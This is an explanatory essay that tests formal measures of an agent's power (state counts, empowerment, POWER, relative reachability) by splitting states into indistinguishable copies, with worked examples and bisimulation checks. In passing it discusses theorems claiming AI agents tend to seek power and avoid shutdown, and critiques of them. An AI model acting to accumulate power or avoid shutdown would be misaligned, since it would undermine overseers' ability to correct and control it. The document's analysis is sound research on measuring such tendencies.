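# Testing measures of power with duplicated, indistinguishable states

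## The three measures and the environment used to test them

A formal measure of power is a formula that scores each state of a model by how much an agent in that state can control. Much of the interest in such measures comes from research on artificial intelligence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that without one it is hard to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and equally hard to notice that people are gradually losing it. Several candidates exist, and before anyone relies on one, it makes sense to check that its score depends on what the agent can do, not on how someone happened to draw the model.

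*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the video game Pac-Man so that a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state and stays there for good. Suppose someone relabels that one state as a thousand states that show the same screen and behave the same way ever after. The game plays exactly as before, so the player has surely not gained power. If a measure gives the player a higher score after the relabelling, either the measure is wrong or someone has applied it wrongly.

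In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the claim that advanced AI systems would seek power. Thorstad notes that most theorems offered in support of the claim build on the model of Turner and colleagues, and objects that these theorems do not show agents pursuing power to a catastrophic degree. Whether the score tracks control is a separate, more basic question.

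### States, actions and observations

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Turner and colleagues use only these parts and call the result a rewardless process, because they want to vary the agent's goal while holding the world fixed.

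A reward function defines the goal by assigning a numerical reward to every state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, starting with the state's own reward, and the optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s.

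A state is absorbing if every action taken there leads back to it. Turner and colleagues call such states "terminal". "Game over" is an example.

The test also needs an observation map, which the textbook definition leaves out. This map is a function from states to what an observer can register, and two states look the same if they have the same image under it. Papers on fully observable processes can usually ignore the map because every state has its own image, but work on robots and other physical systems often can't. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, a matrix C acts as the agent's sensor. It turns the full future state X into a sensed output Y = CX, and only Y enters the score. If C keeps an object's position and drops its speed, a fast object and a slow one at the same spot have the same image.

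The test environment has three states, s0, A and B, which all look different. The agent starts in s0, where action a always leads to A and action b always leads to B. Both A and B are absorbing. The environment is unrealistic, but it is small enough to calculate every score by hand, and it has no noise, delays or detours that could obscure the result.

### Counting reachable states

The crudest measure is the number of states the agent can get to. More exactly, the reachable-state count of s is

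count(s) = the number of states that some policy enters from s with positive probability, including s itself.

The count is of raw states, meaning states as the model labels them. From s0 the agent can be in s0, A or B, so the count is 3. From A the count is 1.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted to train an artificial helper to assist another agent without knowing that agent's goal. They proposed having the helper maximise the other agent's choice, speculating that being able to reach many future states is useful for almost any goal. One of their three estimates of choice, "discrete choice", is a count of reachable states. When they computed it for every cell of a small grid world, open cells scored higher than cells near walls, and the dead end scored lowest, as one would hope.

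Their version differs slightly from the one above, though the difference does not matter here. It covers the states the agent may occupy after exactly n transitions under its own policy. In the three-state environment it therefore gives 2 rather than 3, provided the policy gives both actions nonzero probability. The starting state is excluded because the agent cannot stay there.

Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the count is impractical to estimate in a large or continuous state space and that it ignores probabilities, so a state the agent reaches one time in a million adds as much as a state it reaches every time. One remedy is to weight each state by how reliably the agent can reach it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines reachability as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a given state, with an optional discount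 for the time it takes. In the three-state environment, A and B each have reachability 1 from s0 without the discount and γ with it. The discounted sum over all three states is 1 + 2γ, which approaches the plain count of 3 as γ approaches 1. The plain count is a fair stand-in here because the environment is deterministic.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) began from a similar intuition. Othello players had found that it helps to seek positions with many available moves. But scoring a situation by the number of available actions can be misleading because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, different actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. For example, a hundred buttons wired to the same lamp give an agent no more control than one button.

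Their solution borrows from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's action as a message, the world as a noisy line, and the agent's later sensor reading as what comes out at the other end. The agent has control to the extent that its choice of action can be recovered from the reading. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

empowerment(s) = max over p(action) of I(action; later observation).

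The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that the observation gives about the action. It equals H(observation) − H(observation | action), where H = −Σ p log₂ p is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions. This distribution is used only to score the state and does not have to match how the agent will behave, so an agent with a firm preference for A still has the power to go to B.

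In the three-state environment, suppose the agent at s0 chooses a with probability p. The action fully determines the outcome, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the outcome, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At p = 0.9 this is about 0.47 bits. Its maximum is 1 bit, at p = 1/2, so the empowerment of s0 is 1 bit. At A every action has the same result, so the observation carries no information about the action and empowerment is 0.

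Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, that in a discrete deterministic world empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach. Two such states give log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Looking further ahead does not change this result. Researchers often compute empowerment over sequences of n actions, and although there are 2ⁿ such sequences here, they all end in A or B. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score the whole path instead of just its endpoint, and let the agent react to what it sees along the way, but the result is still 1 bit because there are only two possible paths from s0.

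Klyubin and colleagues deliberately measure the effect of an agent's actions at the agent's own sensor, which matters for the question about duplicated states. For example, turning a page of a book with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feel of the moving hand counts as well. They add that a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect of it, you will never know you have that control, and it does not count towards your empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, write that empowerment quantifies the options "available and visible" to the organism.

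Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) extended empowerment to continuous state spaces in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They define it as the capacity between the choice of actions and the resulting successor state, rather than the resulting observation, and describe it informally as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states that the agent can bring about. The two definitions agree if every state has its own observation, as in the three-state environment, but can differ when several states share one. The test therefore uses two versions of empowerment, one computed on raw states and one on observations.

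Empowerment has a known weakness that is easy to confuse with the one at issue here. Its formula doesn't include goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the score can be high in a world where the agent can achieve nothing it might want. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot decides which controls respond. If the robot enables seven switches that have no bearing on the goals, the person can do one of eight things at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals, only 13 paths remain, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore enable the useless switches. The person would still control something real, though pointless, because the switches exist and their positions look different. A duplicated "game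 over" state gives the agent no such control.

### POWER

The third measure brings goals back in. Turner and colleagues adopt a view they find among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Reward functions represent goals, and V*(s) says how well an agent that starts in s can do by a given reward function. So they average optimal value over many reward functions, with two corrections, and write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

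POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution and E is the average over draws.

The first correction subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent's choices can't affect it. The second multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ. The discount weights on all later steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the inverse turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

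For s0 the calculation is short. The best policy looks at the rewards of A and B, goes to the better one and stays there forever, so

V*(s0) = R(s0) + (γ/(1 − γ)) × max(R(A), R(B)).

Subtracting R(s0) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ cancels the discount rate γ and leaves max(R(A), R(B)). POWER at s0 is therefore the average of the larger of the two rewards.

To get a number one has to say how the rewards are distributed. A common choice, and the one Turner and colleagues use for their own worked figures, is to give every state an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Any distribution in which each raw state gets its own independent reward will go by the name per-state draw. Under the uniform one, POWER at s0 is the expected maximum of two uniform draws, which is 2/3. To see why, pick a threshold x between 0 and 1. The larger draw is at most x only if both draws are, and the probability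 of that is x². So the larger draw exceeds x with probability 1 − x². For a quantity between 0 and 1, the average is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

The result also follows without calculus. Two random points cut the unit interval into three pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length, 1/3. Two of those pieces lie below the larger point, so its average value is 2/3.

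At A the agent has no choice, so POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. Turner and colleagues report the same two figures, 1/2 for an absorbing state and 2/3 for a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places. An agent with no options still has POWER of 1/2 because that is the average reward of the state where it is stuck. The excess over 1/2, here 1/6, comes from being able to choose.

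According to Turner and colleagues, one advantage of POWER over empowerment is that it needs no arbitrary horizon. They give an example of a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows, while POWER does. However, POWER depends on the reward distribution. If A always has reward 1 and B always has reward 0, then A has POWER 1 and B has POWER 0, although the agent is equally stuck in both. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some distributions give even a dead end the maximum score, and they prove that their main results hold for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. This helps with a lopsided distribution but does not determine how many rewards to draw. When each state gets its own draw, the number of draws is the number of states in the model.

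### What a measure of control should leave unchanged

The scores in the three-state environment, by direct calculation, are these:

| Measure | At s0 | At A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state count | 3 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| POWER, uniform per-state draw | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The values 3 and 2/3 are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared. The order within each row is right, because the agent has a choice in s0 and none afterwards.

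Now replace B with k copies, B1 to Bk, which all have the same image under the observation map as B and the same observable future. Anyone watching the agent will see what they would have seen before, either A forever or something that looks like B forever. The agent has no new outcome at its disposal that anybody could tell from an old one. A measure of control should therefore give s0 the same score in both models:

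score(s0, model with B1 to Bk) = score(s0, model with B).

If a measure gives s0 a value of 3, 1 bit, or 2/3 before the split, it should give the same value afterward for every k. A decrease would count against the measure as much as an increase.

The copies must look alike to every observer, including the agent, a requirement deliberately chosen to be hard to object to. Klyubin and colleagues judge sameness by what the agent itself can sense, which leaves room for the objection that an agent with poor eyesight may still have effects that matter to others. That objection does not apply here. Researchers can still argue about when real states meet the requirement, since they disagree about how far a model's states are a matter of choice. But if the states do meet it and the score still changes, the change cannot come from the agent being able to do more.

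## Splitting a state into copies that no observer can tell apart

Splitting a state B replaces it with k copies, B1 to Bk. Every copy has B's observation and B's probability of moving to each other state under each action. B's probability of staying in B becomes each copy's total probability of staying among the copies. Transitions that led into B now lead to the copies, with the same total probability.

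In the pseudocode below, P(t | s, c) is the probability of moving to state t when the agent takes action c in state s.

```
split(model, B, k, kind):
    replace state B with states B1, ..., Bk
    for each copy Bi:
        observation(Bi) = observation(B)
        for each action c available in B:
            for each state t other than B:
                P(t | Bi, c) = P(t | B, c)
            divide P(B | B, c) among B1, ..., Bk
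    for each state s other than B, and each action c with P(B | s, c) > 0:
        if kind is "agent-chosen":
            replace c in s with k actions c1, ..., ck,
            where ci does what c did but leads to Bi instead of B
        else:
            P(Bi | s, c) = P(B | s, c) / k, for every i
    return model
```

We can choose how to divide P(B | B, c) among the copies, because only the total matters. The simplest choice is to have each copy Bi return to itself with the full probability, so that an absorbing state becomes k absorbing copies.

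### Who selects the copy

Most of the results depend on the branch near the end of the pseudocode, which determines whether the agent or chance selects the copy. In Pac-Man, for example, a programmer might store the direction in which the player was moving when the ghost struck, in a variable that nothing ever reads. The model then has four "game over" states and the player picks among them, so this is an agent-chosen split. If the variable holds the output of a random number generator instead, it is a chance split.

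There is also a variant in which chance picks but the agent can try again. In this redraw split, one action keeps the agent in its current copy and another sends it to a random copy. With k = 2, the base environment and its three splits look like this:

```
Base model      s0 --a--> A         s0 --b---> B

Agent-chosen    s0 --a--> A         s0 --b1--> B1
                                    s0 --b2--> B2

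Chance          s0 --a--> A         s0 --b---> B1 (probability 1/2)

or  B2 (probability 1/2)

Redraw          from s0: as in the chance split
                from B1 or B2: action a stays in the same copy,
                               action b leads to B1 or B2 (1/2 each)
```

A, B and the copies in the agent-chosen and chance splits are absorbing.

In the redraw split, the agent can only decide whether to stay if it knows which copy it is in, although copies are supposed to look alike to everyone, including the agent. It has this knowledge because policies in the formalism depend on the raw state. A measure that maximises over policies, as POWER does, therefore lets the agent act differently in B1 and B2 even when the observation map gives both the same image. The redraw split is meant to expose this assumption that the agent can tell the copies apart. Observers see B from then on, whatever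 the agent does with the label.

One of Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems uses a construction related to the agent-chosen split. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single absorbing state and argue that agents would tend to avoid it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a network in which the agent can step from any state to any other but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents would tend to enter it. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then people could make agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are substantially similar and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with that reply but points out that it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

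Substantial similarity is not enough for the test, though. If each Dreamland state stood for a different number of counted sheep, someone who could read the agent's memory could tell the states apart. The theorem also uses "copy" in a different sense. One set of possible futures contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. In this sense, the future that starts in A is a copy of the future that starts in B, even though A and B look different.

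### Checking the copies with bisimulation

Anyone who follows the procedure exactly gets genuine copies. But people make mistakes when they build models, and they may also want to look for copies in a model that someone else built. The standard tool is bisimulation, which sorts states into classes that behave alike. A sorting is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy two conditions:

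1. observation(s) = observation(t);
2. P(C | s, c) = P(C | t, c) for every action c and every class C.

Here P(C | s, c) is the sum of the probabilities of moving from s to each state in C. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use essentially these conditions to simplify simulated worlds for testing AI agents. They prove that merging bisimilar states does not change the world's "interface", which is the set of probabilities of what the agent will observe given what it does.

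Condition 2 needs the sum because action a leads from B1 to B1 and from B2 to B2 in the redraw split, so comparing raw destinations would separate the two copies. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that if the record of a run includes the identity of every raw state, two parts of a model count as different even when they differ only in how their states are numbered.

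Condition 1 matters just as much, because condition 2 alone would allow all the states, including s0, A and B, to be merged into one class. Every action leads from that class back into it with probability 1. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) require only condition 2 for a partition to be homogeneous. However, their algorithm can start from any partition and refine it only as far as necessary, so one can start by grouping the states that look the same.

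This is called partition refinement, and the k = 2 case is short enough to do by hand. Grouping by observation gives three blocks: {s0}, {A} and {B1, B2}. Only the last has more than one state, so it is the only one that could break up. For the redraw split, the probabilities of moving from each copy into each block are:

| From | Action | Into {s0} | Into {A} | Into {B1, B2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
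| B1 | a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B2 | a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | b | 0 | 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
| B2 | b | 0 | 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

B1 and B2 agree under both actions, so the procedure separates no states and stops. In the agent-chosen and chance splits, the copies are absorbing, so every row is again 0, 0, 1.

A model with a hidden difference takes more passes. Suppose B1 leads to W1 and then to C, where a red lamp stays on forever, while B2 leads to W2 and then to D, where the lamp is green. B1 and B2 look the same, and so do W1 and W2. The first pass splits the block {W1, W2}, because W1 leads to {C} and W2 doesn't. It leaves {B1, B2} whole, because both states lead to {W1, W2}, which was still a single block. The second pass splits {B1, B2}, because W1 and W2 are now in separate blocks, and the third pass changes nothing.

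The procedure always ends, because every pass that changes anything adds at least one block and there can't be more blocks than states. A model with n states therefore needs at most n − 1 such passes. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives the same bound for a closely related procedure. Partition refinement is also practical for models far too big to check by hand. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) describes a standard version whose running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the model.

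Unlike the definition above, Mohagheghi and Salehi's definition of bisimulation lets action names differ, so each action in one state needs only some action in the other with the same effect. This is the right standard for comparing a whole model before and after an agent-chosen split. The base model has one action b where the split model has b1 and b2, but all three lead to a state indistinguishable from B, so the agent can do the same things from s0 in both models.

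However, it is too lenient for checking copies. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) describes two versions of a game. In one, button A makes the character jump and button B makes it crouch, and in the other the buttons are swapped. A player who knows the controls can do equally well in either. But anyone who presses button A and watches will find out which version is running, so the two starting states are not copies.

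Bisimulation is also sometimes too strict, separating states that no observer could tell apart. Castro and colleagues give an example in which chance determines the outcome on the first step from one state and on the second step from another, but the outcome becomes visible only afterwards. Observers would see the same sequences with the same probabilities from both states, yet the states are not bisimilar. This mistake is safe for our purposes because we only lose a test case.

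Distinguishing the two cases may not even be a mistake if observers can experiment freely enough. An observer who could save the game after the first step and replay it from there would get the same result every time in one case and a mixture of results in the other. In *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, Deng and Feng prove that for a broad class of finite processes, two states are bisimilar exactly when a suitable family of tests cannot tell them apart.

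In a model estimated from data, two states that behave identically might have estimated probabilities of 0.301 and 0.298, so a test for exact equality would treat them as different. The procedure in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) therefore tolerates small differences. Rosas and colleagues warn that looser merging distorts the interface, so a score that changes slightly after such a merger proves little. Copies made by hand don't have this problem because their probabilities match exactly.

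### Why the check leaves out rewards

Castro and colleagues' definition for Markov decision processes requires equal rewards instead of equal observations. That makes sense when planning for a fixed task, where states with different rewards need to be kept apart. It would not work here, because under a per-state draw B1 might get a reward of 0.31 and B2 one of 0.87, and with uniform draws the probability that the two match exactly is zero. If the check included rewards, B1 and B2 would count as different states and no split would ever count as a split into copies, so the test would never apply to POWER and POWER could not fail it.

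Rewards can also make the check too lenient. Suppose s0 has reward 0 while A and B both have reward 1. A check based on rewards and transitions would merge A and B, even though anyone can tell them apart, and so remove the agent's only choice. Bastankhah and colleagues note more generally that bisimulation with respect to one reward function may discard features that matter for control under another.

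If an agent can perceive its reward, such as points on a screen, that reward belongs in the observation map, and two "game over" screens with different points are not copies. The rewards that POWER draws do not belong in the map, because nobody in the model sees them.

### False copies

The check can only be as good as the model and observation map it uses. It is easy to end up with states that seem to be copies but aren't.

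A modeller can mistake two different states for copies by overlooking a later state that reveals which one the agent entered. Bastankhah and colleagues describe two states in which the agent stands at the same spot beside a door, which is locked in one and open in the other. The same sequences of actions lead to both states, so a representation that groups states by how the agent reaches them treats the two as one. Even if the door looks the same in both states, the agent's possible futures differ because it can walk through only the open door. Partition refinement will separate the states, but only if the model includes what happens when the agent tries the handle.

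The difference may also be visible to someone other than the agent. Suppose a warehouse robot can park in either of two bays, and a supervisor can read the bay numbers but the robot's camera can't. Rosas and colleagues argue that a simulation for testing a robot can leave out whatever that robot could never detect, such as quantum effects. This is reasonable when the robot is the only observer that matters. But if the robot chooses where to park, it controls something the supervisor sees, and a higher score might be correct. The observation map should therefore include what both the robot and the supervisor register, and two states should count as copies only if neither observer can tell them apart.

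Modellers sometimes duplicate an action but forget to duplicate the state. If s0 has two actions, b and b′, that both lead to the single state B, the model contains no duplicated states. All three measures pass this easier test because none of them depends on the number of actions as such, so passing it is not evidence of how a measure handles duplicated states. The test is still a useful comparison for the agent-chosen split, which duplicates both the action and the state. If the score stays the same when only the action is duplicated but rises when B is duplicated too, the extra state caused the rise.

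Duplicate objects can be confused with duplicate states. An agent with two identical keys to its door is in a different state from an agent with one, even if the keys are in a pocket where nobody can see them. Suppose the agent loses each key with probability 1/10, independently, before it gets home. It ends up locked out with probability 1/10 if it starts with one key and 1/100 if it starts with two. The states that are copies of each other, as B1 and B2 are, are "has only the first key" and "has only the second key". A model that tracks each key separately has four raw states for the pocket, and these form three classes: no keys, one key and two keys.

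### Two controls

Even a correctly built split can give a misleading result if the scoring code has a bug or if the change in score means less than it seems to. Two more runs help with these problems.

The simplest check is to rename the states without splitting them, for instance calling A "X" and B "Y". No score should change. If one does, the measure or its code depends on the states' names or order, and its results on real splits can't be trusted until someone finds out why. The renaming must also apply to everything else defined on the states, including the observation map and, for POWER, the reward distribution. If A always has reward 1 and B always has reward 0, swapping the names without swapping the rewards changes the problem and may therefore change the score. Running the split procedure with k = 1 is also a renaming, because it only turns B into B1.

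The other control is to split A and B equally, into A1 to Ak and B1 to Bk, with the same kind of split for both. It helps to add two states to the environment, p, where every action leads to A, and q, where every action leads to B. The agent has no choice in either state, and any measure that treats A and B alike will give p and q the same score in the base model. Now suppose that splitting only B makes q score higher than p, and that splitting both makes their scores equal again, but higher than before. Equal splitting has then raised the scores without changing the ranking of p and q, while the one-sided split has changed the ranking. A shift in level makes scores hard to compare between models, but a change in ranking is worse, because an agent using the measure to choose between p and q would now prefer q, although it has no more control there than in p.

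## Counting reachable states before and after the split

The reachable-state count fails the test. In the base model, the agent can reach 3 states from s0, counting s0 itself. After the split, it can be in s0, A or any of B1 to Bk, so the count rises to k + 2. With a thousand copies, as in the Pac-Man example, the count is 1,002.

The agent-chosen, chance and redraw splits all give a count of k + 2. The chance split does so because each copy has probability 1/k, and the count includes every state with positive probability. The redraw split also raises the copies' own counts. B is a dead end with a count of 1, but an agent in B1 can reach every other copy by drawing again, so B1 has a count of k. A still has a count of 1, although an agent in A is no more stuck than an agent in B1.

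Counting observations instead of states solves the problem here. The agent can produce three different observations from s0, whatever k is and whichever split the modeller used, and only one from A or any of its copies.

### Adding up reachability

A less drastic change keeps the raw states but weights each one by its reachability, which is the highest probability of ever reaching it, discounted by γ for each step. In the base model, these weights sum to 1 + 2γ from s0, or 3 without discounting.

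In the chance split, an agent that wants to reach B1 can only take action b, which leads there with probability 1/k, so the reachability of B1 is γ/k. The k copies together contribute γ, as B did before the split, so the sum stays at 1 + 2γ. Summed reachability therefore passes this version of the test, with or without discounting.

Counting reachable states fails the agent-chosen split. The agent can go straight to any copy, so each copy contributes γ and the sum is 1 + (k + 1)γ, which approaches k + 2 as γ approaches 1.

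In the redraw split, the agent can keep drawing until it gets the copy it wants. Let x be the reachability of B1 from s0. The first draw takes one step and succeeds with probability 1/k. If it fails, the agent is in the wrong copy and faces the same problem again, so

x = γ × [1/k + (1 − 1/k) × x], which gives x = γ / (γ + k(1 − γ)).

At γ = 1 this is 1, because an agent that never stops drawing will eventually get any copy it wants. The whole sum is 1 + γ + kx, which also approaches k + 2. For k = 10, direct calculation gives:

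| Model | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.80 | 2.98 | 3 |
| Chance split | 2.80 | 2.98 | 3 |
| Redraw split | 6.64 | 11.07 | 12 |
| Agent-chosen split | 10.90 | 11.89 | 12 |

Discounting limits the redraw score, because finding one particular copy after a long search adds little to it. At γ = 0.9 the score stays below 11 however many copies there are, whereas in the agent-chosen split it grows without limit as copies are added.

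Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure of human power from a similar sum. For each goal a person might have, they take the discounted probability that the person attains it and raise that probability to the exponent ζ. They then add the results and take the base-2 logarithm of the total. They want ζ greater than 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses, and they suggest ζ = 2.

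In their framework, a goal is a set of states. When they compare their measure with empowerment, they treat each final state as a separate goal. Ignoring the discount, these goals give s0 a score of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit in the base model and log₂(k + 1) after an agent-chosen split. After a chance split, the score is log₂(1 + k × (1/k)²) = log₂(1 + 1/k), which is about 0.58 bits for two copies and almost zero for a thousand. So the measure can also fail in the other direction, making a person appear to lose nearly all their power because of a relabelling. But the framework doesn't require this choice of goals. If "be in any of B1 to Bk" is a single goal, the score is 1 bit in every case.

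### Relative reachability

Reachability is best known in AI safety as a way to measure side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, wanted agents to do their task without needless disruption, such as breaking a vase that happens to stand in the way. They compare the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, for example the state the environment would be in if nobody had deployed the agent, and add up the reachability that has been lost:

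d(s; s′) = Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

Here R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much side effects matter.

The later version of the paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divides the sum by the number of states, so every state has the same weight, 1/|S|. One of its worked examples has two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four states. Breaking the first vase makes the state with both vases intact and the state with only the second vase broken permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 1/2.

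The max in the formula keeps gains in reachability from cancelling losses. Krakovna and colleagues have good reason to prevent this, since an agent could otherwise destroy a plate of sushi on a conveyor belt, put a vase in its place, and receive no penalty because it had opened up as many possibilities as it had closed off.

For the three-state environment, we use waiting in s0 as the baseline and leave out discounting and the division for now. In the base model, entering A makes s0 and B unreachable, for a penalty of 2. Entering B makes s0 and A unreachable, so the penalty is also 2.

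Now apply the chance split. Entering A costs 1 for s0 and 1/k for each of the k copies, so the total is still 2. Entering B1 costs 1 for s0, 1 for A, and 1/k for each of the other k − 1 copies:

1 + 1 + (k − 1)/k = 3 − 1/k.

The reachability of B1 has gone up from 1/k to 1, but the max discards that gain. The agent therefore receives an extra penalty of 1 − 1/k for not being in states that look exactly like its current one, a side effect that nobody could observe.

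The split can change what the agent does. Suppose k = 2, β = 1, and the task gives the agent 0.3 more reward for ending up in B than in A. In the base model the penalties are equal, so the agent goes to B. After the split, the penalty for B is 0.5 higher than for A, so the agent goes to A.

Summed reachability passes the chance split, but a penalty built from the same quantities fails it. The sum falls by 2 either way, from 3 at s0 to 1 at A or B1. The extra penalty comes entirely from the rule that ignores gains. That rule makes sense in the sushi and vase cases, but it goes wrong when chance decides which of several identical things happens.

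The other two splits give different results again:

| Model | Penalty for entering A | Penalty for entering B or a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2 |
| Agent-chosen split | k + 1 | k + 1 |
| Chance split | 2 | 3 − 1/k |
| Redraw split | k + 1 | 2 |

In the agent-chosen split, both penalties grow by the same amount because entering any final state makes k others unreachable. In the redraw split, an agent that enters A can no longer reach any copy of B, while an agent in B1 can still reach them all. So the same invisible label can push the agent away from B, towards it, or neither, depending on how a programmer implemented the label.

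How often the agent incurs the extra penalty depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the state the agent would be in had it never acted, the baseline stays at s0 and the agent incurs the extra penalty at every step it spends in B1. The later version of the paper favours a stepwise baseline, which is the state the agent would be in had it skipped only its latest action. In the chance split, the agent then incurs the extra penalty once, on entering the copy. However, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was the right choice. If an agent opens a door to go shopping, the open door becomes the default, and the penalty discourages the agent from closing it. She leaned towards something closer to the original baseline, under which the spurious penalty would keep recurring.

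### Dividing by the number of states

Dividing the penalty by the number of states doesn't correct for the extra copies, because it shrinks the penalties for entering A and for entering a copy by the same factor. In the chance split, the divided penalties are 2/(k + 2) for entering A and (3 − 1/k)/(k + 2) for entering a copy. With ten copies these are about 0.17 and 0.24. The difference gets small when k is large, but the penalty for entering a copy is still nearly 1.5 times the penalty for entering A.

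The division also shrinks the legitimate part of the penalty. In the base model, the penalty for entering A is 2/3. After a chance split into a thousand copies, it is 2/1,002, or about 0.002, although the agent has given up as much as before. A β chosen using the base model would then make the penalty 334 times too weak. In the agent-chosen split, the divided penalty instead rises from 2/3 towards 1, so the division limits the inflation but doesn't remove it.

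This matters partly because only some values of β work. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent had to push a box out of its way without getting it stuck in a corner, and the undivided penalty produced the right behaviour for β between 0.05 and 2. That forty-fold range could absorb a modest rescaling, but not a factor of 334. Krakovna and colleagues also say that the right β depends on the environment and the penalty, and that a way to set it automatically would be useful.

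### Large state spaces and the choice of weights

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, since it needs the reachability of every state from every other. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) also points out that the naive calculation grows with the square of the number of states. Copies add to the calculation without adding any new behaviour. The base model has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, and a split into a thousand copies has just over a million.

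Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing the penalty over a set of representative states. This would help with copies if the set contained only one state from each class, which someone would have to ensure. They also describe a variant that gives partial credit for reaching similar states.

Another suggestion is to give each state its own weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others. Each copy could get a weight of 1/k, so that together they weigh as much as B did. In the redraw split, this returns both penalties to 2. But in the agent-chosen split, the penalty becomes 2 for entering A and 3 − 1/k for entering B1, whereas the two were equal without the weights. In the chance split, the weights widen the existing gap from 1 − 1/k to 1 − 1/k². This happens because an agent in B1 still "loses" the other copies, however little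 each one weighs. Krakovna mentions in the AXRP interview that one can also measure the reachability of sets of states. Treating all the copies as a single target gives a penalty of 2 for both A and B1 in all three splits.

Outside toy models, the number of irrelevant distinctions could be enormous. In the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor worries that such penalties would mostly reflect things people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules. The contributor suggests that an agent unable to see the molecules would treat those states as the same, but adds that poisonous gas is hard to see too. Air molecules are also a poor example of true copies because, as others in the discussion point out, small disturbances of the air later change the weather, which people can observe.

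### Splitting A and B equally

When only the ranking of states matters, it helps to know when duplication preserves it. As before, p always leads to A and q always leads to B, and both have a count of 2 in the base model. Splitting only B into k copies raises the count of q to k + 1 and leaves p at 2. Splitting A into k copies as well raises p to k + 1, which restores the tie.

Relative reachability behaves the same way. After a chance split of both A and B, the penalty for entering any copy of either is 3 − 1/k before the division. The agent no longer has a spurious reason to avoid B, but its penalty is higher than the 2 in the base model.

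Splitting A and B equally can still reverse some rankings. For example, suppose there is another state, u, from which the agent can go to any of three other absorbing states, C, D and E. Before the split, u has a count of 4 and s0 has a count of 3, which is the right order because u offers more outcomes. If A and B each become two copies and nothing else changes, the count of s0 rises to 5 and s0 ranks above u.

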